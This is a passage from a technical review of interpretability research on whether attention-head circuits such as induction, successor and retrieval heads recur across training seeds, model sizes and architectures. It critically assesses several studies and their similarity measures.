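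According to Trott, induction heads meet four of the five standards, and he cites no evidence on the fifth, their place in weight space. He considers function the minimal standard and probably the only necessary one, because different systems often do the same thing in different ways. Meeting the other four can add confidence that two heads are the same kind of thing.

The functional standard is stricter when the function is described more narrowly. More heads will fit "copies a name" than "copies the second name in a pair", so two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a head recurs.

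### Previous-token heads in 36 runs

Trott tested position and development on previous-token heads. He used Pythia models of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with nine seed runs of each, and examined 16 checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from every run. He gave the models sentences from ten English stories and calculated how much attention each head pays to the token just before the current one. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score of head $h$ is

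$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1)$$

where $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $i-1$. The sum starts at 2 because the first token has no predecessor.

In run after run, the score of the strongest head rose steeply at around 1,000 training steps, when the model had read about 2 billion of its 300 billion tokens. On average, the curves had a correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same model size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that start low, jump once and level off will correlate strongly. The timing is also approximate, because Pythia's developers saved no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. A jump at step 550 would look the same as one at step 950. Still, a run in which these heads appeared at step 50 or step 50,000 would have stood out.

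Their location varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Trott suggests that training may have more than one stable outcome. When he instead scored heads by the ratio of attention to the previous token to attention to the current one, the timing results held but the position results did not. The apparent spread of positions therefore depends partly on how a previous-token head is defined.

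Trott's study shows that all the runs develop a head that attends to the previous token. It doesn't show whether those heads do the same job, because he measured only attention, not what the heads contribute to the model's predictions. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, several heads shared a rule for attending to recent tokens but seemed to copy different information.

In a follow-up, *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) also tested whether ablating heads changes a model's performance. They looked for heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, for example by attending from "lamb" to "marinated" in one sentence and to "friendly" in another. They scored each model by how well the distance between its two internal vectors for "lamb" predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses are. In the main release of Pythia-14M, head 2 of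 layer 3 put an average of 76% of its attention on the informative word, and this attention grew during training along with the model's score. Ablating the candidate heads lowered the score.

Rivière and Trott reproduced the analysis of training in all the seed runs of the 14-million-parameter model. But the behavior that recurs across runs may be simpler than disambiguation. The informative word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would also attend to it. When the researchers put other words between the two, or used a verb as the clue, the heads in this model were only partly robust. Some heads in the 410-million-parameter model were much more robust.

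### A stability score for every head

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of seed runs so far, with 1,210 small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. It scores every head, not just those of a known type, by how closely other runs reproduced its attention pattern. In 24 of the configurations, the models had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, came with or without MLPs, and used either Adam or AdamW as the training algorithm. Each was trained 50 times on 2 billion tokens of web text. The other two configurations were GPT-2 Small with Adam and with AdamW, each trained five times on 9 billion tokens.

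Attention patterns are convenient for this purpose because their rows and columns are the tokens of the prompt, which are the same for every model. Queries and keys have no such common coordinates. The researchers chose one run $m$ as the anchor and compared its head $i$ with every head $j$ in the same layer of another run $n$. For each prompt $p$, they wrote out the two attention patterns as long vectors, took the cosine of the angle between them, and averaged over a set $P$ of 100 prompts:

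$$\bar{s}^{(m,n)}_{ij}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{\mathrm{vec}\,A^m_i(p)\cdot\mathrm{vec}\,A^n_j(p)}{\lVert A^m_i(p)\rVert_F\,\lVert A^n_j(p)\rVert_F}$$

They then kept only the best match in run $n$ and averaged over the other $N-1$ runs:

$$S^{(m)}_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\max_j\,\bar{s}^{(m,n)}_{ij}$$

Taking the best match solves the numbering problem, since the matching head can be in any slot. A stability of 1 means every other run has a head in that layer with the same attention pattern. Attention weights are never negative, so the score cannot fall below 0.

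### The dip in the middle layers

In a model with 8 layers, 8 heads per layer and MLPs, trained with Adam, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again towards the end. Other deep configurations showed the same pattern. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models.

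Bali and colleagues tested whether the middle-layer heads do recur in other runs, but a layer higher or lower. When they allowed matches from any layer, scores rose only slightly and the overall trend stayed the same. Most of the best matches still came from a similar depth, although heads in the middle layers matched with neighbouring layers more often than other heads did.

Stability also depended on the training algorithm. AdamW differs from Adam in how it applies weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Switching from Adam to AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without MLPs, but barely changed how well the models predicted text. Models that perform about equally well can therefore differ in how reproducible their heads are, which is evidence that recurrence doesn't depend on the task alone.

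Bali and colleagues suspected that large weights were a cause of instability, because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all eight configurations with 8 layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.84. In the two versions of GPT-2 Small, it was −0.51 and −0.82. They also list eight correlations of exactly 1 or −1 for the two-layer models, but these are uninformative because a straight line fits any two points.

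### What the cosine score picks up

The cosine can be high for heads that do different things and low for heads that perform the same operation, which limits what these results reveal about the heads. The table shows this with a few small cases worked out by hand, where each pair gives the attention that two heads pay to the same tokens.

| First head | Second head | Cosine | Relation between the heads |
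|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | 0.99 | They share the first token but otherwise read different ones |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | They read the same token and may write unrelated things |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.71 | The second may do half of what the first does |
| (0.88, 0.12) | (0.12, 0.88) | 0.27 | They have opposite preferences |
| (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.65 | The same opposite preferences, with query weights half as large |

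The top row is realistic because many heads put most of their attention on the start marker, which carries no information about the text. If the shared 0.9 goes there, the two heads can only get information about the text from the remaining 0.1, which they put on different tokens. Excluding the start marker would lower their cosine to 0. A layer full of heads that mostly attend to the marker could therefore look very stable even if its heads attend to different words in each run.

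The score also ignores the OV part entirely. Even a perfect 1.0 means only that two heads look in the same places.

Conversely, a score of about 0.70, like the one in layer 5, doesn't necessarily mean that the computation changed. Two runs could divide the same work differently between heads, as with the transformers trained on independent hidden processes. If one run averages two tokens with a single head and another uses a separate head for each token, the cosine between the first run's head and its best match is only 0.71. Nobody has checked whether this explains the dip in Bali and colleagues' models.

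The last two rows suggest one way AdamW could make heads appear more stable between runs. Smaller query weights give smaller attention scores, so the softmax spreads attention more evenly, and evenly spread patterns resemble each other even when the heads favor different tokens. In the example, halving the query weights raises the cosine from 0.27 to 0.65, though each head still gives more attention to a different token. Bali and colleagues confirmed that AdamW keeps the heads' outputs smaller, which fits their view that controlling the size of the weights makes heads more reproducible. However, some of the added stability may still come only from flatter attention.

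Matching can also inflate the score, because several heads in the anchor run may match the same head in another run. If the anchor's first layer had eight near-identical heads and the other run had only one such head, all eight would score close to 1. Bali and colleagues found that heads within a single run resemble each other most in the early and late layers and least in the middle. The early and late heads may be easier to match simply because they are less distinctive.

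Stability also depends on prompt length. It fell sharply as the researchers lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to the greater variety of interactions between tokens. Some of the fall follows from how the score is calculated. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head's attention is identical there. If one head always attends to the current token and another always attends to the previous token, they match only on the first token. Their cosine over a prompt of $n$ tokens is therefore $1/n$, which is 0.20 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50. A stability figure thus applies only to the set of prompts used to measure it.

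The dip is still real. The layers were tested on the same prompts with the same number of candidates, so differences in these can't explain why layer 5 scored lower than layer 1. But the score measures only where heads attend. Showing whether a head with a describable job has recurred also requires measuring what heads output.

### The residual stream and the unstable heads

Runs with different heads can still arrive at similar predictions. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was consistently more stable across runs than the heads that write to it. They could not compare the streams directly, because each run has its own coordinates, so they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). This measure first records, within each run, how similar the activations for every pair of prompts are. After centring, this gives one matrix per run, $K$ and $L$, and the measure is

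$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}$$

CKA is high if prompts with similar representations in one run also have similar representations in the other, even if the two runs use different directions. This is a much looser requirement than having the same attention at every token, so the residual stream would probably look more stable than the heads under these two measures even if both were equally reproducible. Applying CKA to the heads' outputs as well would have been a fairer comparison. Still, we would expect this finding if training fixes a layer's total contribution more firmly than how that contribution is divided among heads.

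Bali and colleagues also report that unstable heads become more important in deeper layers. To measure importance, they zeroed each head of the anchor run and recorded how much worse the model's predictions became on 100 prompts. Within each layer, they correlated the heads' stability with this damage. The correlation tended to become more negative in later layers, meaning that heads with fewer counterparts in other runs did more damage when removed.

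This would be an awkward result for circuit research, because the heads that researchers most want to explain would be the hardest to find again. But the evidence is weak. The researchers describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and with only 8 heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers had 50 trained runs of most configurations, so repeating the ablations with other anchors would show whether the trend is real.

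### Strong and weak universality

Another way to avoid the problems of similarity scores is to study networks small enough for researchers to work out the whole algorithm. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) did this in *A Toy Model of Universality*, which splits the universality hypothesis into two versions. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, the models share underlying principles, but each one implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

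Their networks learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. One example is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. Given elements $a$ and $b$, the network has to predict the result, $ab$. The main architecture has one hidden layer and no attention heads, so the study is evidence about recurrence between training runs in general rather than about heads specifically.

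The algorithm relies on representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. On the clock, it can turn the number $a$ into a rotation by $2\pi ka/113$, where the whole number $k$ sets the rate. The network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$ and multiplies them, which gives $\rho(ab)$. For every possible answer $c$, it then computes a score, the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$. If $c$ is the right answer, the two matrices cancel to leave the identity, which has the largest possible trace. On the clock, the score is

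$$2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

It peaks when $c$ equals $a+b$ on the clock. Any of 56 different rates would work, and a network can use several at once because their peaks add up at the right answer.

There is good evidence that the networks use this algorithm. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely combined the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Only two of the six non-trivial representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and removing the rest of that variance left the loss unchanged.

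The networks learned this kind of algorithm across groups, architectures and random seeds, but they varied in which representations they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. A researcher who had examined one network could predict that the next would use rotations, but not which ones.

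Addition on a 113-hour clock may exaggerate how arbitrary training is. Multiplying every number by $k$ preserves addition and turns one rate into another, so all 56 rates suit the task equally well and only chance can decide between them. Text has no such exact symmetry, and some features are clearly more useful than others for predicting it. But symmetry cannot fully explain the arbitrariness, because the representations of other groups differ in size.

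### Three circuits for one retrieval task

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, makes a similar comparison for attention heads. The task is to follow a chain of references, as in "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?". In training, random vectors replaced the letters, and each input contained four interleaved chains with three links each. Muşat trained three transformers, each with 12 layers and one head per layer, so the order of heads within a layer could not cause confusion.

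All three models learned the task almost perfectly, and each used only 4 of its 12 heads. In every model, the earliest of the four linked the two tokens of each pair, so that later heads could find one token by looking for the other. This is the same first step as in induction. Muşat describes the circuits as very different after that step. The smallest circuit that solves the task needs three heads, and none of the models learned it.

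Muşat inferred the circuits from attention patterns and then tested them. He replaced the idle heads' attention with a fixed pattern, and the working heads' attention with an ideal version that put all the weight on the expected token. The mean squared error stayed below 0.05. Disabling one of the remaining paths then raised it to between 0.17 and 0.89, except for the shared first head, where it stayed between 0.05 and 0.1. So the only head that recurred in all three models looked the least important.

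That figure is low partly because of how the test was designed. The first head helps later heads attend to the right token, but Muşat had already fixed their attention on that token, so they no longer depended on the first head for this. In an intact model, the same head might matter a great deal.

The order of learning varied less between runs than the circuits did. In a separate set of 64 models with one to eight layers, the error on each link of the chain always fell before the error on the next. Similarly, Trott found that the timing of previous-token heads was more consistent than their location. But Muşat's training objective rewarded each link separately, and a model can hardly reach the second link without the first, so the task itself makes any other order unlikely.

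Three models are a small sample, and they had plenty of unused capacity. There are 495 ways to place four heads in 12 single-head layers, before considering what each head does. A language model's heads have to serve many tasks at once, which might leave less freedom. However, the low stability of middle layers in Bali and colleagues' models suggests that some freedom remains.

### Abilities that appear in some runs only

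All these comparisons assume that the runs can do the same things. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that this is often untrue of small language models. They studied ten initialisations of each size of Pythia model from 14 to 410 million parameters, and tested whether each run could copy a string, repeat an earlier phrase, continue a pattern and complete the indirect-object sentence about John and Mary. They counted an ability as present if the model's most likely prediction for a single prompt was the right token.

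The same ability appeared at very different points in training and never appeared in some of the smaller runs. All ten runs at 160 and 410 million parameters learned to copy the string. When an ability appeared, the probability of the right answer usually jumped between one checkpoint and the next, and several heads developed relevant attention patterns at the same time.

To test whether those patterns were the cause, the researchers took the checkpoint just before the jump and gave selected heads their attention patterns from the next checkpoint. Changing up to 16 heads this way recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint could apparently do the rest of the computation and lacked only the right attention patterns. Because both checkpoints came from the same run, the result does not show that attention patterns from one run would work in another.

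Runs of the same size also differed in how consistently they relied on the same heads across prompts. For seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, Baherwani and colleagues listed the 16 most influential heads on each of two copying prompts. The two lists shared 10 heads in the default run but only 2 in another, barely more than random lists would. Whether a researcher finds a compact set of copying heads could therefore depend on which run they study.

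The variable timing seems to conflict with Trott's finding that previous-token heads appear at around 1,000 steps in every run. The timing probably differs because some attention patterns are harder to learn than others. Looking one token back is simple and useful on almost any text. In experiments on artificial data, Baherwani and colleagues found that attention patterns became harder to learn as the context grew longer, and that patterns covering an intermediate share of the tokens were often the hardest.

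One of these experiments used a one-layer transformer with eight heads. Each of its 16 outputs depended on three particular input bits. The model learned the outputs abruptly, one after another. In one jump, two heads together learned the pattern for a single output. The order and timing of the jumps varied with the starting weights. When the researchers biased the heads towards the correct patterns, the model learned the whole task almost at once, so finding the patterns had been the main obstacle.

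These results add a condition to any claim that a circuit is universal, which is that every training run compared must be able to do the task. A run that cannot do it provides no evidence about whether the circuit's heads recur. The 26-head indirect-object circuit comes from one training run of GPT-2 Small, and Baherwani and colleagues report that runs of about that size with different seeds often lack the ability altogether. Their test used one sentence, so some of those runs might succeed on other sentences.

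## Comparing heads across sizes, architectures and model families

Seed runs keep the architecture and the training data fixed. Models from different developers usually differ in both, so a head that recurred in all of them would be stronger evidence for natural components. Researchers have reported several named types of head in many models.

Such reports can support two claims. The weaker is that every model has a few heads that matter for a given task, and the stronger is that those heads do the same thing in every model. Suppose that removing two heads ruins arithmetic in each of two models. The heads might fetch the numbers in one model and keep the answer in the right format in the other. Both models would then depend on a few heads, but they would not have a component in common.

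Sparsity is also easy to find. If the importance of the heads in a 1,000-head model fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the top five would account for 31% of the total, regardless of what they did. The six-model ablation study found damaging sets of five heads in every model. This result therefore supports the weaker claim, but the stronger one needs evidence from studies of what the heads do.

### Induction heads

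Induction heads have the longest record of comparison across models. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ablated individual heads more than 50,000 times. Their definition of an induction head requires only a sequence of repeated random tokens, so they could apply the same test to every model.

In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In-context learning, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, improved during the same period. The difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there, in models of very different sizes. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, improved very little.

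To test whether the link was causal, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns a separate $\sigma(\alpha)$, between 0 and 1, for each head. With these "smeared" keys, a head can match on the preceding token without help from a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier. The experiment implies that previous-token heads recur in ordinary transformers partly because the architecture has no simpler way to do their job.

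The ablations covered only small models. For the largest ones, the evidence was that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together, sometimes tracked over only 15 checkpoints. Later studies have partly filled this gap. The zero ablations described earlier showed that induction heads matter for predicting synthetic sequences in models with up to 3 billion parameters. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that induction heads emerged in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion training tokens.

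The presence of induction heads that pass the test is well established, but how much a model relies on its strongest ones varies more. In Richard Wang's experiments, removing the top five destroyed most of GPT-2 Small's copying ability but hardly any of GPT-2 Medium's.

### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, defined successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", from the weights, without running the model on any text. They took the embedding $e_t$ of a token, passed it through the first MLP and the head's OV part, and converted the result to logits with the model's final matrix, $W_U$:

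$$\mathrm{logits}(t)=\mathrm{MLP}_0(e_t)\,W_VW_O\,W_U$$

A head passes the test for "Monday" if it gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day. To count as a successor head, it must pass for more than half the tokens in eight sequences, including days, months, letters and the numbers up to 200. A head with random weights would pick the right successor of a number about once in 200 tries, so luck is not a plausible explanation for such a score.

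Gould and colleagues found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL have them, but GPT-2 Large, which is between those two in size, does not. So size alone does not determine whether a model has a successor head.

They also examined how these heads represent numbers, which is better evidence for the stronger claim than the test score is. Using a sparse autoencoder on Pythia-1.4B, they found features for the last digit of a number. The feature for 2, for example, was present in "32", "172" and "February". Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the successor head promote "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. The edits worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, and failed for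 days and letters. The researchers also used autoencoders to find similar last-digit features in Pythia-2.8B and a version of GPT-2 Medium.

Heads that pass the test can still differ in how general their rule is. Gould and colleagues tried the heads on Roman numerals, which they had left out of the definition. The best heads in all the Pythia models they tested scored well, but the original Llama-7B generalised poorly.

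They tested ablation only in Pythia-1.4B, by replacing the direct contribution of its successor head, L12H0, with an average. On each of 64 prompts with numbered lists, this lowered the logit of the right answer more than ablating any other head did. On ordinary text, however, predicting successors accounted for only 38% of the head's reduction in loss. The head also completed acronyms, copied earlier tokens, and predicted numbers that were larger than an earlier one but not next in order. Another 29% of the reduction fitted none of these categories.

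So the label "successor head" describes only one of L12H0's jobs. The analysis of ordinary text covers only this head, so it doesn't show whether successor heads in other models also complete acronyms. Two successor heads could have nothing in common except the successor rule.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that find information in a long text. They inserted a sentence at a random point in thousands of tokens of irrelevant text and asked the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token if it paid more attention to that token than to any other and the model then generated the same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the inserted sentence and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied, its retrieval score is

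$$\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and called any head that scored above 0.1 a retrieval head. In models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5), about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, while 45% to 73% scored zero.

They also removed these heads in several model families, so their causal evidence is broader than that for successor heads. Removing the top 50 retrieval heads brought every model's score on the insertion test below 50, whereas removing random heads did much less harm. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, removing retrieval heads also hurt answers to questions about news articles and answers that involved step-by-step reasoning, but it hardly affected answers the model gave directly from its own knowledge.

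However, the score does not measure what a head writes, and an ordinary induction head could pass as a retrieval head. Suppose the inserted sentence recommends eating a sandwich and the model has already generated "eating a". An induction head could match this phrase in the text and attend to "sandwich". If the model then generates "sandwich", the score counts this as retrieval. Some retrieval heads may therefore be induction heads, though finding the start of the relevant sentence requires more than induction.

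Researchers still use the original definition, as *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) does in work on improving how models use long texts. In *HydraHead*, Tan and colleagues instead measured each head's contribution to the logit of the correct answer, which takes account of what the head writes. But a head could contribute to that logit in ways other than retrieval, so the two measures test different things.

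Wu and colleagues also correlated the retrieval scores of heads in different models. The correlation was above 0.8 between a base model and versions developed from it, but below 0.1 between model families. They attribute the low correlation to different training recipes. The high correlation shows that further training mostly leaves the retrieval heads in place. It isn't evidence that the same heads arise independently, because the later versions inherit the base model's weights. The study's 11 models come from only about six separate pretraining runs.

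The low correlation is weak evidence that the heads do different jobs. It seems to come from comparing maps of the scores by layer and head number, and the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two training runs with the same recipe could therefore also have a low correlation, even if every retrieval head in one had an exact counterpart in the other.

### One algorithm, changing heads

Tigges and colleagues came closer to testing the stronger claim. They followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training on four tasks, including the indirect-object sentences about John and Mary. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

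Individual heads changed function during training, while performance on the tasks stayed roughly the same. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped acting as one at around 30 billion. The model's main successor head, L5H9, lost that role late in training, just as L11H0's successor behavior grew stronger. A list of important heads made at one checkpoint can therefore be wrong at a later one in the same training run.

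To find out whether the algorithm also changed, the researchers picked out the heads that filled each role in the indirect-object circuit at each checkpoint. A head had to pass a test of the relevant behaviour, and ablating it had to hurt performance. For each step of the algorithm, they then calculated

$$\frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads with the expected role}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that could affect that step}}$$

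The first ratio covers the name movers and copy-suppression heads, which directly determine the answer. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of an earlier word that the model is already likely to repeat. The second ratio covers the S-inhibition heads, and the third covers the heads that detect the repeated name. Once the circuit had formed, all three ratios stayed fairly stable, even as individual heads joined and left it. The first stayed above 70%, and the others were generally above 50%. The ratios were also high in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

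This is much better evidence of a recurring mechanism than a count of important heads, because it includes tests of what the heads do and how they affect one another. It bears on three of the five correspondences that Trott proposed: function, development and relations. But with ratios near 50%, other mechanisms may also contribute, and Pythia-160M lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models.

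The effect of ablating a head is a poor guide to what the head does, because the same behavior can hurt performance in one model and help in another. Copy-suppression heads hurt performance on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, where they lower the logit of the correct name. They help in Pythia, where they mostly lower the logit of the wrong name because that name appears more often.

Pythia models of different sizes also share an architecture and training data, so components are more likely to recur among them than among less similar models. The shared data could explain why abilities appeared after similar amounts of training across sizes. Baherwani and colleagues found that small Pythia models trained with other seeds often lacked the indirect-object ability, so the regularity across sizes may not hold across seeds.

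Tigges and colleagues report that larger models have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9. They compare at most six model sizes, too few for a correlation of 0.6 or 0.72 to be statistically significant. Only the 0.9 correlation, for the task of choosing a later year, would pass the usual threshold.

### Comparing connections through the weights

Some evidence that these relations hold outside Pythia comes from Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They measured how much the directions that one head writes overlap with the directions that a later head reads. The composition score, the measure from Elhage and colleagues that Richard Wang used to group heads, gives more weight to directions where a head's weights are large. The projection kernel counts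 all directions equally:

$$\mathrm{PK}=\sum_{i=1}^{d_h}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The angles $\theta_i$ describe how closely the two sets of directions line up. If the heads share exactly ten directions and the rest are at right angles, the score is 10. In GPT-2 Small, where each head uses 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, two random heads would score $64^2/768\approx5.3$ on average.

Circuit researchers had already identified several of the strongest links in GPT-2 Small, such as those from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads. Another link ran from the S-inhibition head L8H10 to the queries of the name mover L9H6. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that the method also recovers known relations among the indirect-object heads of BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. These models come from other developers and have different architectures, so they are a harder test than another size of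 Pythia.

The choice of measure still matters. In GPT-2 Small, the projection kernel and the composition score had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 across all pairs of heads, but −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. Two researchers using different measures could therefore agree about the general pattern of connections but draw quite different diagrams of the strongest ones.

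### Induction without attention heads

Some language models have no attention heads at all. Mamba, for example, processes text with a running state in each layer, which it updates at every token:

$$h_i=F_a(c_i)\circ h_{i-1}+F_b(c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the output of a small local filter (a convolution) that mixes the current token with the few before it. $F_a$ determines how much of each entry in the old state to keep, and $F_b$ determines what to add. A transformer can attend to any earlier token, but Mamba has to carry information from distant tokens forward in its state.

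Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with Pythia-160M, which had the same tokenizer and training dataset. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features after every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens.

The best correlations between features averaged 0.74 for Pythia and Mamba, 0.76 for Pythia and another seed run, and 0.81 for two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore reduced the similarity only slightly more than changing the seed did. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

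The small gap between 0.74 and 0.76 may overstate how similar Mamba's features are to Pythia's. Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match in Mamba as in the other seed run, which makes a good match more likely. The features with the highest correlations were also mostly simple ones that respond to individual tokens, such as a particular punctuation mark, and these would be useful to any model with the same tokenizer.

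The comparison of circuits is more relevant to attention heads. Wang, Ge and colleagues used path patching to trace how Mamba completes a repeated pattern. They found that the important information enters the state of layer 17 one token after the answer. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where the answer is "sat", this would happen at "on". The local filter combines "cat" and "sat" at that token, and the layer stores the combination in its state. When "cat" appears again, the model uses the stored combination to retrieve "sat".

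A transformer also stores "sat" together with "cat", but a previous-token head does this at the position of "sat". The researchers do not know why Mamba does it one token later, and they found early signs of the same delay on the indirect-object task. They say the two models use the same induction algorithm, but acknowledge that they compared the circuits only qualitatively.

If a mechanism recurs in a model without heads, heads cannot be essential to it. The smeared-key transformers also support this conclusion, because they too can perform induction without a previous-token head. These models share the operation of storing each token with its predecessor and looking it up when the predecessor returns. This favours weak over strong universality and counts against treating heads as the true basis of this computation.

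It is less clear how much the recurrence reveals about neural networks. Any system that predicts what followed the last occurrence of a token has to keep some record of which token followed which, so at that level of description the task nearly determines the algorithm. The recurrence would be more surprising for a task with several equally good solutions.

### Grouped-query attention and concentrated circuits

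Architecture may also affect how many heads a task seems to need. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values. The Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, with six or seven heads sharing one set of keys and values, called a key-value head.

Venkatesh tested the indirect-object task, induction on random tokens, and recall of facts such as the capital of France. For each model, he removed heads in order of importance until performance fell by 80%. The table shows how many heads he removed. He tested factual recall both on the facts each model knew and on a smaller set that every model in the family knew.

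| Model | Query heads | Key-value heads | Indirect object | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts the family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 144 | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 48 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 56 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 112 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

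Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits into one or two heads, while ordinary attention spreads them over tens to hundreds, and that architecture predicts this better than size does. The figures for factual recall fit this best, but the indirect-object task took only two to five removals in Pythia, and induction took up to six in Qwen2.5. The text also gives eight removals for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, while the detailed results give one. Pythia-160M scored far below chance on the induction test, but Richard Wang found clear copying in that model, so the test may not have suited it.

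The larger difficulty is that removing a head is a different operation in the two families. In Qwen2.5, removing a key-value head disables every query head that shares it, which in Qwen2.5-1.5B is half the heads in a layer. In each Qwen model, the five "top heads" for the indirect-object task all share one key-value head, so they are probably the same removal counted five times.

Counting removals as a share of the heads that can be removed separately reverses the comparison on the indirect-object task. One removal is 1.8% of the key-value heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while two removals are 0.5% of the heads in Pythia-1.4B, so the Pythia circuit is more concentrated by this measure. On factual recall, the share is still smaller for Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 1.8% compared with 13% for Pythia-1.4B, on the facts that each family could recall.

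Even that difference may not reflect a concentrated circuit for facts. In both larger Qwen models, the most damaging removals for factual recall and for the indirect-object task involve the same first-layer key-value head. The two tasks have little in common, so this head may be general-purpose, like those the six-model ablation study found in the first two layers. Venkatesh found that removing a random head from a middle layer did no harm, but removing one from the first layer could still cause general damage. Measuring the effect on ordinary text would be a better check.

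A general-purpose head could also explain the apparent stability of the Qwen circuits. Venkatesh found the same top heads for easier and harder facts, whereas the top heads changed in the two larger Pythia models. He suggests this stability would make Qwen circuits more reliable for safety monitoring. But a head necessary for almost everything the model does would rank at the top for any set of facts, and monitoring it would reveal little about a particular behaviour.

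The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of grouped-query attention. As Venkatesh acknowledges, Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. He also gave them differently worded prompts for factual recall. He considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation but says testing it would require matched models trained with and without it. Even if that test supported his explanation, it would explain only how many heads a task needs, since two models can each depend on a single head and use it for different things.

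## What a cross-model comparison would have to show

Two lists of important heads are not enough to show that two models share a head. Seven requirements would rule out the main ways such a comparison can mislead. Each prevents a different error, so a study that meets only six can still reach the wrong conclusion.

### A job defined in advance

Before they examine the new model, researchers should decide what the head is supposed to do, which prompts and measurements they will use, and what score counts as a match. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the definition until some head fits it.

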